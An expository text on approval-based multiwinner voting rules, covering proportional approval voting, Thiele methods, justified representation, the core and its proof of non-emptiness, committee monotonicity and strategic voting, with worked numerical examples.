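If all voters kept to one party, a list system would do the job with less trouble. Phragmén and Thiele were more interested in voters who mix candidates from several parties. Janson applies both their methods to an example of Phragmén's with three seats, shown here with the candidates renamed:

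| Number of voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 1,034 | p, q, r |
| 519 | s, t, u |
| 90 | p, q, t |
| 47 | p, s, t |

Approval voting elects p, q and r, who have 1,171, 1,124 and 1,034 approvals. None of the 519 voters in the second group gets a representative, although they make up almost a third of the electorate. PAV elects p, q and t with 2,305.5 points, compared with about 2,077.7 for {p, q, r}, so the second group gets one member it approves of. The seat goes to t rather than s or u because t has the most support outside the group. PAV produces this result without using any information about parties.

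PAV is a compromise between approval voting and approval Chamberlin–Courant, which give a voter's second approved member full weight and no weight respectively. Lackner and Skowron illustrate this with an academic society that elects a steering committee of four. With the candidates renamed, the 12 ballots are:

| Number of voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | p, q |
| 3 | p, r |
| 2 | p, s |
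| 1 | q, r, u |
| 1 | t |
| 1 | u |
| 1 | v |

Approval voting elects p, q and r, and s and u tie for the last seat with two approvals each. Approval Chamberlin–Courant elects p, t, u and v, the only committee with an approved member for every voter. This committee includes t and v, who have one supporter each, but leaves out q and r, who have four each. PAV elects p, q, r and u. It chooses u over s because one of u's two supporters would otherwise have no approved member, while both of s's supporters already have p. Two voters still have no approved member.

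All three rules induce approval voting when there is one seat. With more seats, the designer can choose any weights between these extremes or beyond them. Lackner and Skowron (2017), in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, explain that weights that fall more slowly than PAV's favour large groups, while weights that fall faster favour small ones. With weights of 1/j², for instance, a party's seats would grow roughly with the square root of its votes. Some theorists defend such a rule for assemblies because they think small populations should have more representatives than strict proportionality would give them. A designer who wants proportionality has little choice of weights, because weights far from 1/j can give a party fewer seats than its exact share rounded down.

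### PAV for rankings

A ranking does not show which candidates a voter approves, so top-ℓ PAV treats each voter's first ℓ candidates as approved. Boratyn and Stolicki study the version in which ℓ equals k. They note that it differs from Thiele's rule because every voter has to approve exactly k candidates, even a voter who likes only one.

In the running election with ℓ = 2, five voters approve a and x, three approve b and x, two approve a and y, and three approve b and z. The leading committees of two are:

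| Committee | Voters with two approved members | Voters with one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| {a, x} | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| {b, x} | 3 | 8 | 12.5 |
| {x, z} | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Top-2 PAV elects a and b, so every voter's first choice has a seat. Giving the same approvals equal weight elects a and x, who together have 15 approvals, two more than a and b have, but three voters approve neither a nor x. If a voter's second approved member counted for λ points, {a, x} would score 10 + 5λ and overtake {a, b} once λ exceeded 0.6. The harmonic weight of 1/2 is slightly below that threshold.

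When ℓ is 1, each voter approves only one candidate, so only the first weight applies and top-1 PAV is the same rule as SNTV. With one seat, top-k PAV is top-1 PAV, so it induces plurality.

### A grid of rules

Faliszewski and colleagues define SNTV, Bloc, k-Borda, Chamberlin–Courant and top-ℓ PAV by separate formulas, but all five fit in one grid of scoring vectors and weight vectors. Each cell below names the rule and the two-member committee it elects in the running example. The last column gives the winner when the same scoring vector is used to fill one seat.

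| Scoring vector | Equal weights (1, 1) | Harmonic weights (1, 1/2) | First only (1, 0) | One seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | SNTV: {a, b} | SNTV: {a, b} | SNTV: {a, b} | a |
| 2-approval | highest 2-approval totals: {a, x} | top-2 PAV: {a, b} | 2-approval Chamberlin–Courant: {a, b} | x |
| 3-approval | highest 3-approval totals: {b, x} | top-3 PAV: {b, x} | 3-approval Chamberlin–Courant: six pairs tie | b |
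| Borda | k-Borda: {b, x} | harmonic Borda: {a, b} | Borda Chamberlin–Courant: {a, b} | b |

The weights can matter only once there is a second seat, and their effect depends on the scoring vector. Under plurality they make no difference. Under 3-approval, all 13 voters approve b and 11 also approve x, so b and x win the two seats if a voter's second approved member has any weight. If only the first counts, all two-member committees containing b tie, because b already satisfies every voter.

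In the Borda row, harmonic Borda gives the second member half weight and elects {a, b}, with 59 points to 56.5 for {b, x}. If the second member has weight λ, {a, b} scores 52 + 14λ and {b, x} scores 43 + 27λ, so {b, x} wins once λ exceeds 9/13, or about 0.69.

Harmonic Borda does not always elect the same committee as Chamberlin–Courant. *Map of Elections* (2024) gives an example with four candidates, renamed here. Three voters rank p first and q second, while the fourth ranks s first, q third and p last. Chamberlin–Courant elects {p, s} because this committee includes every voter's first choice. Harmonic Borda elects {p, q}, which gets 4 points from each of the first three voters and 1 from the last. A quarter of the voters get neither of the two seats, which is hard to call unfair. D'Hondt's method would also give both seats to a party with three voters over a party with one.

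Harmonic weights do not make every scoring vector proportional, though they improve the result in the earlier election between parties of 18 and 12 voters, in the version with balanced orders within each party. There k-Borda gave the larger party all three seats. Harmonic Borda gives it two seats and the smaller party one, because that committee scores about 179.3 points, against 174 for one drawn entirely from the larger party.

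With two seats, however, harmonic Borda gives both to the larger party, by 136 points to 135. PAV gives each party one, since a first seat for 12 voters adds 12 points and a second seat for 18 voters adds only nine. The rules differ because harmonic Borda counts the points that voters give to the other party's candidates. The smaller party's voters contribute 22 points to a committee of two larger-party candidates under harmonic Borda, but none under PAV. The match with D'Hondt's method therefore depends on the approval scores as well as the weights.

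### Axioms that select the weights

The case for PAV so far rests on examples in which other rules might do equally well. Lackner and Skowron (2017) make a more general case, which concerns rules that rank all committees of a given size and builds on the counterpart of Young's theorem for approval ballots. The axioms of that theorem are symmetry, consistency, continuity and weak efficiency. Weak efficiency means that replacing members of a committee with candidates whom nobody approves cannot improve the committee. Approval voting, PAV and approval Chamberlin–Courant satisfy all four axioms.

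Adding any one of three further axioms determines the rule. All three concern very simple elections, in which any two ballots are either identical or have no name in common:

- Disjoint equality covers elections in which nobody has more than one approval. It requires that the winning committees be all those made up entirely of approved candidates, provided there are enough of them to fill the seats. This yields approval voting.
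- D'Hondt proportionality requires that the winning committees be exactly those that D'Hondt's method allows. This yields PAV.
- Disjoint diversity requires that some winning committee include a member from each of the k largest parties, or from every party if there are fewer than k. This yields approval Chamberlin–Courant, once we set aside the trivial rule under which all committees always tie.

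The proof for PAV derives the weights from ties. Suppose that x voters support a party with x − 1 seats, and one other voter approves a single candidate who has no seat. The party's quotient for another seat is x/x = 1, and the lone voter's is 1/1 = 1, so D'Hondt's method can give the seat to either. The two resulting committees must therefore have equal scores. One gives x voters an x-th approved member and the other gives one voter a first, so an x-th member is worth 1/x as much as a first. Lackner and Skowron add a third party to fill the remaining seats, and use a separate construction when there are too few candidates for this.

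Similar comparisons settle the other two cases. Under disjoint equality, a seat for a voter who already has several approved members must be worth as much as a seat for a voter who has none, so every member counts fully. Under disjoint diversity, a lone voter's candidate must be able to take a seat ahead of a second member for another party, however large, which is possible only if second members are worth nothing. With one seat, the three axioms no longer conflict, because each leads to the candidate with the most approvals.

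Someone can accept D'Hondt's method and reject PAV without contradicting these theorems. Phragmén's sequential rule and the version of PAV that adds members one at a time also match D'Hondt's method when each voter approves all the candidates of one party and no others. Lackner and Skowron exclude these rules only because they fail consistency. Consistency is a natural requirement when the aim is to maximise a total, but a fair division of seats may not have to maximise one, so a defender of Phragmén's rule could reasonably reject the axiom.

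A committee selection function returns only the winning committees and does not rank the losers, so a theorem about complete rankings does not directly apply. Lackner and Skowron's 2021 paper tries to extend such a theorem to selection functions, but it needs the extra condition that, for any two committees, there is an election in which exactly those two win. Approval voting fails this condition for the same reason as Bloc. Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, also found a gap in the proof. The proof constructs a comparison between committees without showing that it is transitive, meaning that if one committee is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Dong and Lederer say that fixing this seems surprisingly difficult.

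Dong and Lederer take a different approach, working directly with winning committees. Their main additional axiom is independence of losers, which requires a winning committee to keep winning when some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it. They prove that the Thiele methods are the only rules that satisfy this axiom along with symmetry, consistency and continuity. Satisfaction approval voting, which splits one point per voter equally among the candidates that voter approves, violates independence of losers. If a voter approves only two candidates, both losing, and drops one, the other gets a full point from that voter instead of half a point and may overtake a winner.

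Approval voting is the only Thiele method that always meets Dong and Lederer's excellence criterion, which requires that if every candidate of one party has a seat, then so does every candidate of any party with more voters. Suppose there are four seats, a party with 60 voters and four candidates, and a party with 20 voters and one candidate. The criterion rules out seating the smaller party's candidate, because that would leave only three seats for the larger party's four candidates.

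Party-proportionality compares parties by their number of voters per candidate rather than by total voters. The larger party has 15 voters for each of its candidates and the smaller party has 20, so a committee violates the condition if it includes all four of the larger party's candidates but leaves out the smaller party's candidate. PAV is the only Thiele method that always meets this condition, although the condition is weaker than D'Hondt proportionality. In this election, PAV elects three candidates from the larger party and one from the smaller, because a fourth seat for the larger party would add 15 points while a first seat for the smaller party would add 20.

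Dong and Lederer also characterise satisfaction approval voting. They replace independence of losers with weak efficiency and a condition suited to choosing individuals on merit, which requires that if two committees win, so does every committee that keeps their common members and fills its other seats from the remaining members of either. This leaves the rules that weight each ballot according to how many candidates it approves and elect the candidates with the highest weighted totals. Among these, only satisfaction approval voting meets both party-proportionality and a limit on when one party may take every seat. Party-proportionality therefore singles out PAV only among rules that ignore how many losing candidates a voter approves.

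All of these theorems apply to a fixed number of seats. Dong and Lederer note that a rule could therefore use approval voting for two seats and PAV for three without violating any of their axioms, and they name further conditions that would rule this out. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) avoids the problem by defining each rule with a single infinite sequence of weights for committees of every size.

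## Which groups are guaranteed seats

PAV matches D'Hondt's method when every voter approves all of one party's candidates and no others, but in most approval elections the ballots overlap and there are no clear parties. Theorists therefore ask which groups of voters must get representatives, and how many. The standard axioms come from *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014).

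### Justified representation

With n voters and k seats, an equal share is one seat for every n/k voters. This number is the Hare quota. The two axioms require the following of every committee that a rule elects:

- **Justified representation.** If at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of these voters approves a committee member.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR).** For every t from 1 to k, if at least t × n/k voters all approve the same t candidates, at least one of these voters approves t or more committee members.

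The first axiom is the case t = 1 of the second.

Justified representation requires only one satisfied voter in each group because no rule can always satisfy them all. Suppose 12 voters fill three seats, so the quota is four. For each of the candidates p, q, r and s, two voters approve that candidate alone. The other four voters each approve one of the pairs {p, q}, {q, r}, {r, s} and {s, p}, with a different pair for each voter. Each candidate has four supporters, but one candidate must lose, and two of the loser's supporters approve nobody else. The committee still provides justified representation because the loser's other two supporters each approve a winner.

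Approval voting fails even the weaker axiom. Suppose there are three seats and three voters. One voter approves only p, and the other two approve q, r and s. Approval voting elects q, r and s, so a third of the voters have no approved candidate elected. Similar examples exist for every larger number of seats. With two seats, approval voting can fail only when there is a tie. If half of the voters approve c and none of them approves either winner, each winner has approvals from at most the other half, so c can lose only if it ties with both.

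Whether a group deserves a seat also depends on the quota. In Phragmén's example with three seats, approval voting leaves 519 of the 1,690 voters without a representative. This result satisfies justified representation under the Hare quota, because 519 is below that quota of about 563. Under the Droop quota, n/(k+1), a group deserves t seats if it has more than t times that number of voters. The Droop quota here is 422.5, so the 519 voters deserve a seat. It is the lowest sensible threshold, because k+1 separate groups cannot all exceed it.

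### Why PAV satisfies EJR

Suppose PAV elects a committee W that violates EJR. Then at least t × n/k voters all approve the same t candidates, but each of these voters approves at most t − 1 members of W. So some candidate c among the t is not in W. We can improve W in two steps.

1. Add c. A voter in the group who approved j members now approves j + 1, which adds 1/(j+1) points. Since j is at most t − 1, this is at least 1/t. The group has at least t × n/k voters, so the score rises by at least n/k.
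2. Remove one of the k+1 members. A voter who approves j of them loses 1/j points if one of those j leaves, so the possible losses for that voter add up to 1. For all voters together they add up to at most n. Some member's departure therefore costs at most n/(k+1) points.

Since n/k is larger than n/(k+1), the swap raises the score, so W cannot be a PAV winner. In the example with three voters, adding p to {q, r, s} raises the score by one point, and removing q then lowers it by only 2/3.

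This version of the proof comes from *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026). The original proof by Aziz and colleagues compares the gain with the average loss in a committee of k, which can also be n/k, so it needs an extra step to handle equality. Adding the new candidate before removing one avoids that step and also shows that PAV satisfies EJR with the Droop quota.

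EJR assumes that the voters in the group have t candidates in common, but the proof needs them to share only one unelected candidate. PAV also guarantees the group more than EJR requires. Becker and colleagues show that the group's members approve more than t − 1 committee members on average, so the guarantee does not depend on a single voter.

Only the harmonic weights guarantee seats to every group that deserves them. Suppose a voter's second approved member counted for 0.6 points instead of 1/2. There are eight seats and four parties, each with two candidates and 14 voters who approve both, while eight other voters all approve one further candidate. The quota is 64/8 = 8, so the eight voters deserve a seat. But one of the nine candidates must lose, and leaving out theirs lowers the score by 8 points, while leaving out a party's second candidate lowers it by 14 × 0.6 = 8.4, so the eight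 voters get no seat. With a weight of 1/2, a party's second candidate would add only 7 points, and the eight voters' candidate would be elected.

A weight of 0.4 is too small. Suppose there are seven seats, 12 voters approve the same two candidates, and six other candidates each have five supporters of their own. The quota is 42/7 = 6, so the 12 voters deserve both their candidates. But their second candidate adds only 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 points, less than the 5 points that each of the others adds. Aziz and colleagues use these two constructions to prove that PAV is the only Thiele method that satisfies EJR, among those that give some weight to a voter's first approved member.

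Several other rules satisfy the weaker axiom but not the stronger one:

| Rule | Justified representation | EJR |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | no, from three seats | no |
| Satisfaction approval voting | no, from two seats | no |
| Minimax approval voting | no, from two seats | no |
| Sequential PAV | no, from six seats | no |
| Approval Chamberlin–Courant | yes | no |
| Monroe's rule | yes | no |
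| Phragmén's sequential rule | yes | no |
| Method of equal shares | yes | yes |
| PAV | yes | yes |

The method of equal shares gives every voter the same starting budget, and a candidate's supporters can pool their money to buy a seat. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced it as Rule X. Unlike PAV, it is quick to compute for large elections. Sequential PAV is also quick, but it loses PAV's guarantee.

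Monroe's rule fails EJR because it sometimes represents every voter when EJR would leave some without a representative, a reason some people will find sympathetic. Suppose eight voters fill four seats, and four candidates each have a different pair of supporters. In each pair, one voter approves nobody else and the other also approves p and q. Monroe's rule elects these four candidates, so every voter has a representative. But the four voters who agree on p and q make up two quotas, so EJR requires at least one of them to have two representatives. No committee can do this and also represent everybody. PAV elects p, q and two of the other candidates, which leaves two voters with no representative.

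Even a rule that satisfies EJR can treat a minority poorly. Peters and Skowron adapt an example that Phragmén used against Thiele in 1899. There are five seats. One party has 3,000 voters and four candidates, another has 1,000 voters and four candidates, and everybody also approves a consensus candidate. PAV elects the consensus candidate and gives the other four seats to the larger party, for a score of 7,850. Dividing those four seats three to one seems more natural, but scores only 7,750. PAV's choice satisfies EJR because the quota is 800, so the smaller party's voters deserve only one representative, and the consensus candidate counts as theirs. Phragmén objected that this discourages parties from agreeing on shared candidates. His objection is a good one, since the smaller party would win a seat of its own if its voters stopped approving the consensus candidate.

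### Solid coalitions

The corresponding axiom for rankings, proportionality for solid coalitions, is older; the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed it in 1984. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all prefer each member of some set of candidates to everybody outside that set, though they may order the set's members differently. If the group has at least t × n/k voters, the axiom requires that at least t candidates from the set win seats, or all of them if the set has fewer than t.

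k-Borda fails it in the running election. With two seats the quota is 6.5, and seven voters rank a first. They are a solid coalition for the set {a}, so a must have a seat, but k-Borda elects b and x. It also fails in the earlier election with 18 and 12 party voters, where the minority is a solid coalition larger than the quota but wins no seat.

With the Droop quota, a group in the running election needs more than 13/3 voters to deserve a seat, so the six voters who rank b first deserve one too. {a, b} is then the only committee that satisfies the axiom. SNTV, STV and top-2 PAV all elect it, but of the three, only STV satisfies the axiom in every election.

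Top-3 PAV elects b and x, as k-Borda does, although PAV satisfies EJR. Seven voters rank a first, but once we convert the rankings into approval ballots, their ballots show only that they approve a and two other candidates, including b. PAV's guarantee applies only to the approval ballots, so it does not cover these voters' preference for a over the other two.

Dummett's axiom protects only solid coalitions, which are groups of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else. If a party's supporters rank different outsiders among their own candidates, they may no longer form a solid coalition, even though they still broadly agree.

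### The core

EJR covers groups that agree on t candidates, but voters who agree only in part can also have a reasonable complaint. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, lets any group propose a smaller committee of its own. A group of voters blocks a committee W if there is a set T of candidates such that

- the group has at least n/k voters for each candidate in T, and
- every voter in the group approves more candidates in T than in W.

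A committee is in the core if no group blocks it. Every committee in the core satisfies EJR, because if t × n/k voters all approve the same t candidates but each voter approves fewer than t members of the committee, the group can block it by proposing those t candidates.

PAV can elect committees outside the core. In an example from Peters and Skowron, six voters fill 12 seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 share three approved candidates, and each also approves one candidate of their own. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. PAV elects the three shared candidates and all nine candidates approved by voters 4, 5 and 6, so each voter has three representatives. But voters 1, 2 and 3 are half of the electorate, so they can claim six seats. If they filled those seats with their three shared candidates and their three individual ones, each of them would have four representatives.

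PAV is not obviously wrong here. In any committee in the core, one of the last three voters has at most two representatives while one of the first three has four. Transferring a seat between two such voters would make them equal without changing the total number of approvals. PAV always satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which such transfers are preferred. The core instead gives groups of equal size equal control over seats, so voters who can share representatives get more of them. Peters and Skowron describe this as a choice between a fair distribution of welfare and a fair distribution of power.

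PAV nevertheless stays within a factor of two of the core. Let T be a set of candidates small enough that a group has at least n/k voters for each candidate in T. Then the voters in the group cannot all approve at least 2r + 1 candidates in T, where r is the number of PAV committee members a voter approves. The swap argument proves this as well. If they did, each voter would approve at least r + 1 candidates in T who have no seat, and adding any one of them would gain that voter's 1/(r+1) points. The gains from adding each unelected candidate in T separately would therefore total at least one point per voter in the group, so at least one of these candidates would gain n/k points or more. Removing the least valuable member of the enlarged committee would lose at most n/(k+1) points, so the swap would raise the PAV score.

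Peters and Skowron also prove that no rule that respects the Pigou–Dalton principle can guarantee a factor below two. They call a rule welfarist if it depends only on how many committee members each voter approves, as PAV does. No welfarist rule can always find a committee in the core.

They also show that welfarist rules, which compare committees only by how many representatives each voter gets, can't satisfy a related axiom. In two elections with eight voters and 20 seats, each half of the electorate deserves ten seats. In the first election, a proportional division gives every voter six representatives. In the second, the first four voters share more candidates, so the same division gives them seven each and the other four voters five each. Each election has committees with either pattern. A welfarist rule must prefer the same pattern in both elections, so it gets at least one wrong.

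### The record for small committees

Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proves that every PAV committee is in the core when there are at most seven seats, whatever the number of voters and candidates. With eight seats, a PAV committee can fall outside the core, but at least one of the tied PAV committees is in it.

The proof for seven seats adds up the changes in PAV score from every swap of a member of W outside T for a candidate in T outside W. None of these swaps can raise the score, so the sum is at most zero. A computer check of all possible overlaps between a ballot, W and T shows that each voter who prefers T adds enough to the sum that, if the group were big enough to block W, its gains would outweigh everyone else's losses and make the sum positive.

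The bound is exact. Suppose 27 voters are filling nine seats. Six approve p, q and r, another six approve p, q and s, and the other 15 all approve the same seven other candidates. PAV elects p, q and those seven. The first 12 voters deserve four of the nine seats and can propose p, q, r and s, which would give each of them three representatives instead of two. PAV does not replace one of the seven with r, because adding r would gain 6/3 = 2 points and removing one of the seven would lose 15/7, or about 2.14.

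Six seats is the smallest committee size at which PAV can fail the Droop version of the core. Peters also found committees in the ordinary core for every election with at most 15 candidates, by repeatedly correcting PAV committees that a group could block. That method can fail with 16 candidates, so it did not lead to a general proof.

### Why the core is never empty

Aziz and colleagues had asked whether every election has a committee in the core, and the question stayed open for about a decade. Becker and colleagues proved that the answer is yes. Their proof uses imaginary payments that meet four conditions:

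1. Each voter has a budget of 1 and divides it between payments to approved committee members and a reserve.
2. A voter's reserve is at least as large as each of that voter's payments.
3. The supporters of any losing candidate together hold less than n/k in reserve.
4. No committee member receives more than n/k in total.

If such payments exist, no group can block the committee. Suppose a group wants to replace W with a set T. Let each voter in the group keep their payments to approved members of W who are also in T, and offer their full reserve to each approved newcomer. Every voter in the group approves more members of T than of W, so we can match each approved member who leaves with an approved newcomer and have at least one newcomer left over. By condition 2, the voter offers each replacement at least as much as they paid the member who left. They also offer their full reserve to the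 extra newcomer, so their kept payments and new offers total at least 1.

The group's offers therefore total at least its number of voters. But by conditions 3 and 4, each candidate in T receives at most n/k, and newcomers receive less. So the group has fewer than |T| · n/k voters, which is too few to be entitled to |T| seats.

PAV almost supplies the right payments. Suppose a voter who approves j committee members divides their budget into j + 1 equal parts, one for each of these members and one for the reserve. The first two conditions clearly hold. The reserve, 1/(j+1), equals the amount the voter would add to the PAV score if another candidate they approve joined the committee. If the supporters of a losing candidate together held n/k in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the score by n/k, which the swap argument rules out, so condition 3 also holds.

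Condition 4 can fail because equal division may charge voters too much for the members they share. With four voters and eight seats, n/k is 1/2. Suppose voter 1 approves p, q and r, voter 2 approves p, q and s, and the other two voters approve the same six other candidates. One of the tied PAV committees consists of p, q and those six. Voters 1 and 2 each pay 1/3 to p and 1/3 to q, so p and q receive 2/3 each. No other payments would work for this committee either. If p and q receive at most 1/2 each, voters 1 and 2 spend at most 1 of their combined budget of 2. One of them then has at least 1/2 in reserve, which violates condition 3 for r or s.

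The harmonic entropy rule fixes this by allowing unequal payments but scoring them lower. If a voter divides the budget into d equal parts, including the reserve, the score is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(d−1), as under PAV. To score an unequal division, the rule cuts the largest parts down to a common level and uses the money to make one new part at that level, repeating this until all the parts are equal. It then takes the score of the equal division and subtracts, for each step, the size of the largest part before that step. For example, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) becomes four equal parts in one step, so its score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 4/3, compared with 3/2 for three equal parts.

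The rule considers every committee of k candidates together with all payments that satisfy conditions 1, 2 and 4. It elects the committee that can reach the highest total score. In the election with four voters, the best totals are:

| Committee | PAV score | Harmonic entropy | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and six others | 7.90 | 7.57 | no |
| p, q, r and five others | 7.90 | 7.79 | yes |
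| p, q, r, s and four others | 7.83 | 7.83 | yes |

PAV gives the first two committees the same score. The harmonic entropy rule elects the third, in which each half of the electorate has four seats. This committee loses no points because equal payments give p and q 1/2 each, which satisfies condition 4.

It remains to show that the winning committee also satisfies condition 3. Suppose the supporters of a losing candidate c held at least n/k in reserve. If each supporter creates a new part for c in the way just described, their score rises by exactly their reserve. These payments might exceed the limit for c, but the supporters can scale them back and still gain at least n/k points in total.

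The harder step is to show that removing some member of the enlarged committee lowers the score by at most n/(k+1). Becker and colleagues let voters spend their remaining reserves on approved members until each member either has received n/k or has no supporter with money left. The member who has received the least then has at most n/(k+1). When that member is removed, each supporter's payment to them becomes the supporter's new reserve, and the score falls by at most the sum of these payments. As with PAV, replacing this member with c would therefore raise the score, which contradicts the choice of the committee.

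The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with Becker and colleagues, who had been looking for an approximate result. A version of the proof written for the checker Lean confirms that the core is never empty. The result also holds for the Droop quota, where PAV fails sooner.

Finding the committee with the highest harmonic entropy is computationally hard, as is finding the one with the highest PAV score. But a committee is in the core as long as no single swap would raise its harmonic entropy by much, so a computer can find such a committee quickly by making swaps until none gives a large enough improvement. A drawback is that the rule must reject the committee that gives everybody three representatives in the election with six voters and 12 seats, because that committee is not in the core. Any other rule that always selects a committee in the core must reject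 it too.

### Proportionality with one seat

With one seat, the Hare quota is n, so only the whole electorate is large enough to deserve a representative. EJR therefore has an effect only if all voters approve a common candidate, and then it requires only that at least one voter approve the winner. Aziz and colleagues note that this requirement is weaker than unanimity. For example, if every voter approves p and one other candidate whom nobody else approves, EJR allows any of these candidates to win, although p is the obvious choice.

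The core adds nothing in this case. It excludes a winner w only if w is blocked, which requires all n voters to approve another candidate c and none to approve w.

The Droop quota makes the core more demanding. A group needs more than n/2 voters to propose one candidate, so a majority that approves some c but not w can block w. Approval voting never elects such a w, because more than half of the voters approve c and fewer than half approve w.

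This condition still does not single out approval voting. If the voters in the running election approve their top two candidates, x has eight approvals, a has seven and b has six. Seven voters approve a but neither b nor z, and eight approve x but not y, so b, y and z cannot win. No majority can block x or a, so both are in the Droop core, although only x wins under approval voting.

Proportionality therefore cannot distinguish PAV from approval voting when there is one seat. The two rules differ only when a group smaller than a majority can deserve a seat, or when one group can deserve several seats.

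The harmonic entropy rule also becomes approval voting when there is only one seat. If candidate c wins it, each of c's supporters can split their budget equally between c and the reserve, for a score of 1. Everyone else keeps their whole budget in reserve and scores 0. With s supporters, c receives s/2, which is at most n/2 and so below the limit of n. Condition 4 therefore never forces unequal payments, and the committee's total score is s, the number of voters who approve c.

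With ranked ballots, the result is different and depends on the quota. Under the Hare quota, proportionality for solid coalitions requires only that if all voters rank one set of candidates above the rest, the winner comes from that set. Borda satisfies this because every candidate in the set gets more points than any outsider on every ballot. Under the Droop quota, the same requirement applies when only a majority ranks the set above the rest. Borda fails this version in the running election, where it passes over a even though a majority ranks a first.

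Plurality elects a in that example, but it can fail the test when a majority splits its first-place votes. If three voters rank p > q > r, three rank q > p > r and five rank r first, plurality elects r, although six of the 11 voters prefer both p and q to r. Instant-runoff voting passes the test because the majority's votes stay with p and q until one of them wins.

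## Properties that hold at one seat and fail at several

In the running election, top-2 PAV elects x when there is one seat and {a, b} when there are two, so adding a seat removes the single-seat winner. With three seats, it elects a, b and x. PAV also loses two other advantages of approval voting when there are several seats. Voters can gain by leaving favourites off their ballots, and finding the winners can take far more work than counting approvals.

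### Keeping winners when seats are added

A rule satisfies committee enlargement monotonicity if a larger committee always keeps the members of the smaller one. To allow for ties, the exact definition requires that every winning committee of size k be contained in some winning committee of size k+1, and that every winning committee of size k+1 contain some winning committee of size k. Without the second requirement, a rule could satisfy the definition while electing p alone for one seat and declaring a tie between {p, q} and {q, r} for two.

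Faliszewski and colleagues prove that a committee scoring rule has this property if and only if it is separable, as SNTV and k-Borda are. Bloc is not separable, and it can elect committees of two, three and four members that have nobody in common.

To rule out all other committee scoring rules, the proof starts from the scoring vector that a rule uses for one seat and adds one seat at a time. It compares two committees that differ in one member, c in the first and d in the second. If the difference between the committees' scores is not proportional to the difference between c's and d's one-seat points, some mix of ballots gives c more one-seat points than d but gives the committee with d the higher score. Harmonic Borda produces such a reversal in the running election, where candidate x has 32 Borda points and a has 28, but {a, b} beats {b, x} by 59 to 56.5. Candidate b wins the single seat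 and stays on the committee, so no earlier winner loses their seat in this election. The proof adds ballots to turn such a reversal into an election in which an earlier winner does lose their seat.

A rule that fails the property can often be replaced by a version that adds members one at a time. Sequential PAV, for example, adds the candidate who raises the PAV score most at each step. In the running election with top-2 ballots, it first elects x, who has eight approvals. Adding a or b then raises the score by 4.5, so {a, x} and {b, x} tie at 12.5 points. The highest-scoring committee, {a, b}, has 13, but sequential PAV cannot reach it because x already has a seat.

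Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules*, show that every rule for approval ballots with this property has a procedure that takes the ballots and the current committee and returns the candidates who may join next. They then require this procedure to be consistent, meaning that if two groups of voters would each extend a committee with some of the same candidates, exactly those candidates may join when the groups vote together. Along with a few mild conditions, this leaves rules that add whichever candidate raises a total score most, where a voter's points depend only on the length of the ballot, the size of the committee and the number of approved members. Within this class, they single out sequential PAV by how it treats clones.

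Whether a rule should have the property depends on the purpose of the election. Lackner and Skowron give the example of an employer who does not yet know how many people to hire. The employer needs a ranking of candidates, so that a second vacancy does not change who gets the first job. A group that has bought five items together and finds money for a sixth cannot use a rule that then recommends six different items. On a shortlist of individually strong candidates, someone who deserves one of five places should presumably also deserve one of six.

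For a representative body, there is a good reason to drop the single-seat winner when a second seat is added. Duncan Black considered voters spread along a left-right spectrum. A candidate in the centre is the natural choice for one seat, but with two seats, a moderate from each side may represent the voters better. If the centrist has to stay, only one side gets a member. Similarly, in the running example, candidate x is a compromise whom nobody ranks first, and with two seats every voter can have their first choice instead.

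Proportionality conflicts with keeping earlier winners as seats are added only when ballots overlap. When each voter approves the candidates of one party and no others, PAV matches D'Hondt's method, which awards seats one at a time and so keeps earlier winners. With overlapping ballots, Lackner and Skowron observe that rules that keep earlier winners are typically less proportional, though they know of no formal proof. Sequential PAV, for instance, can fail justified representation from six seats onwards. Phragmén's sequential rule keeps earlier winners and still satisfies justified representation, so a rule can have both properties.

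A committee can also lose because one of its members gains support, which never happens to a single winner under a scoring rule. Suppose {p, q} and {q, r} tie for first under top-ℓ PAV, and a voter who approves p but neither q nor r moves q up one place, into the approved part of the ballot. The committee {q, r} gains a full point, but {p, q} gains only half a point because the voter already approves p, so {p, q} stops winning. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that, when the rising member does not overtake another member, the committee scoring rules that always avoid this are exactly those that give all members equal weight, as Bloc does. Under PAV, the reduced weight of a second approved member also gives voters a reason to misreport.

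### Honest voting

Under approval voting with one seat, voters who care only whether the winner is acceptable to them have no reason to misreport. Leaving an acceptable candidate off their ballot can only hurt that candidate, and approving an unacceptable one can only help someone they do not want. The same reasoning applies to several seats if the k most approved candidates win, a fixed order breaks ties, and each voter wants as many acceptable members as possible.

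This result depends on voters having no finer preferences. In the running election, x wins under approval voting if everyone approves their top two. But if two of the five voters who rank a first and x second approve only a, a wins with seven approvals, while b and x get six each. These two voters prefer that result, even if they consider x acceptable.

Borda is open to manipulation even with one seat. Suppose three voters rank p > q > r > s, q > p > r > s and r > q > p > s. Candidate q wins with 7 points, ahead of p with 6 and r with 5. If the first voter instead reports p > s > r > q, q falls to 5 points and p wins with 6. In the running example, four of the five voters who rank a > x > b > y > z could move b to last place, which would reduce b's total from 38 to 30 and elect x, whom they prefer to b, with 32.

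Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule for rankings always returns one winner and at least three candidates can win, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting or one voter dictates the result. Approval voting is exempt only on the assumption that voters divide the candidates into two classes.

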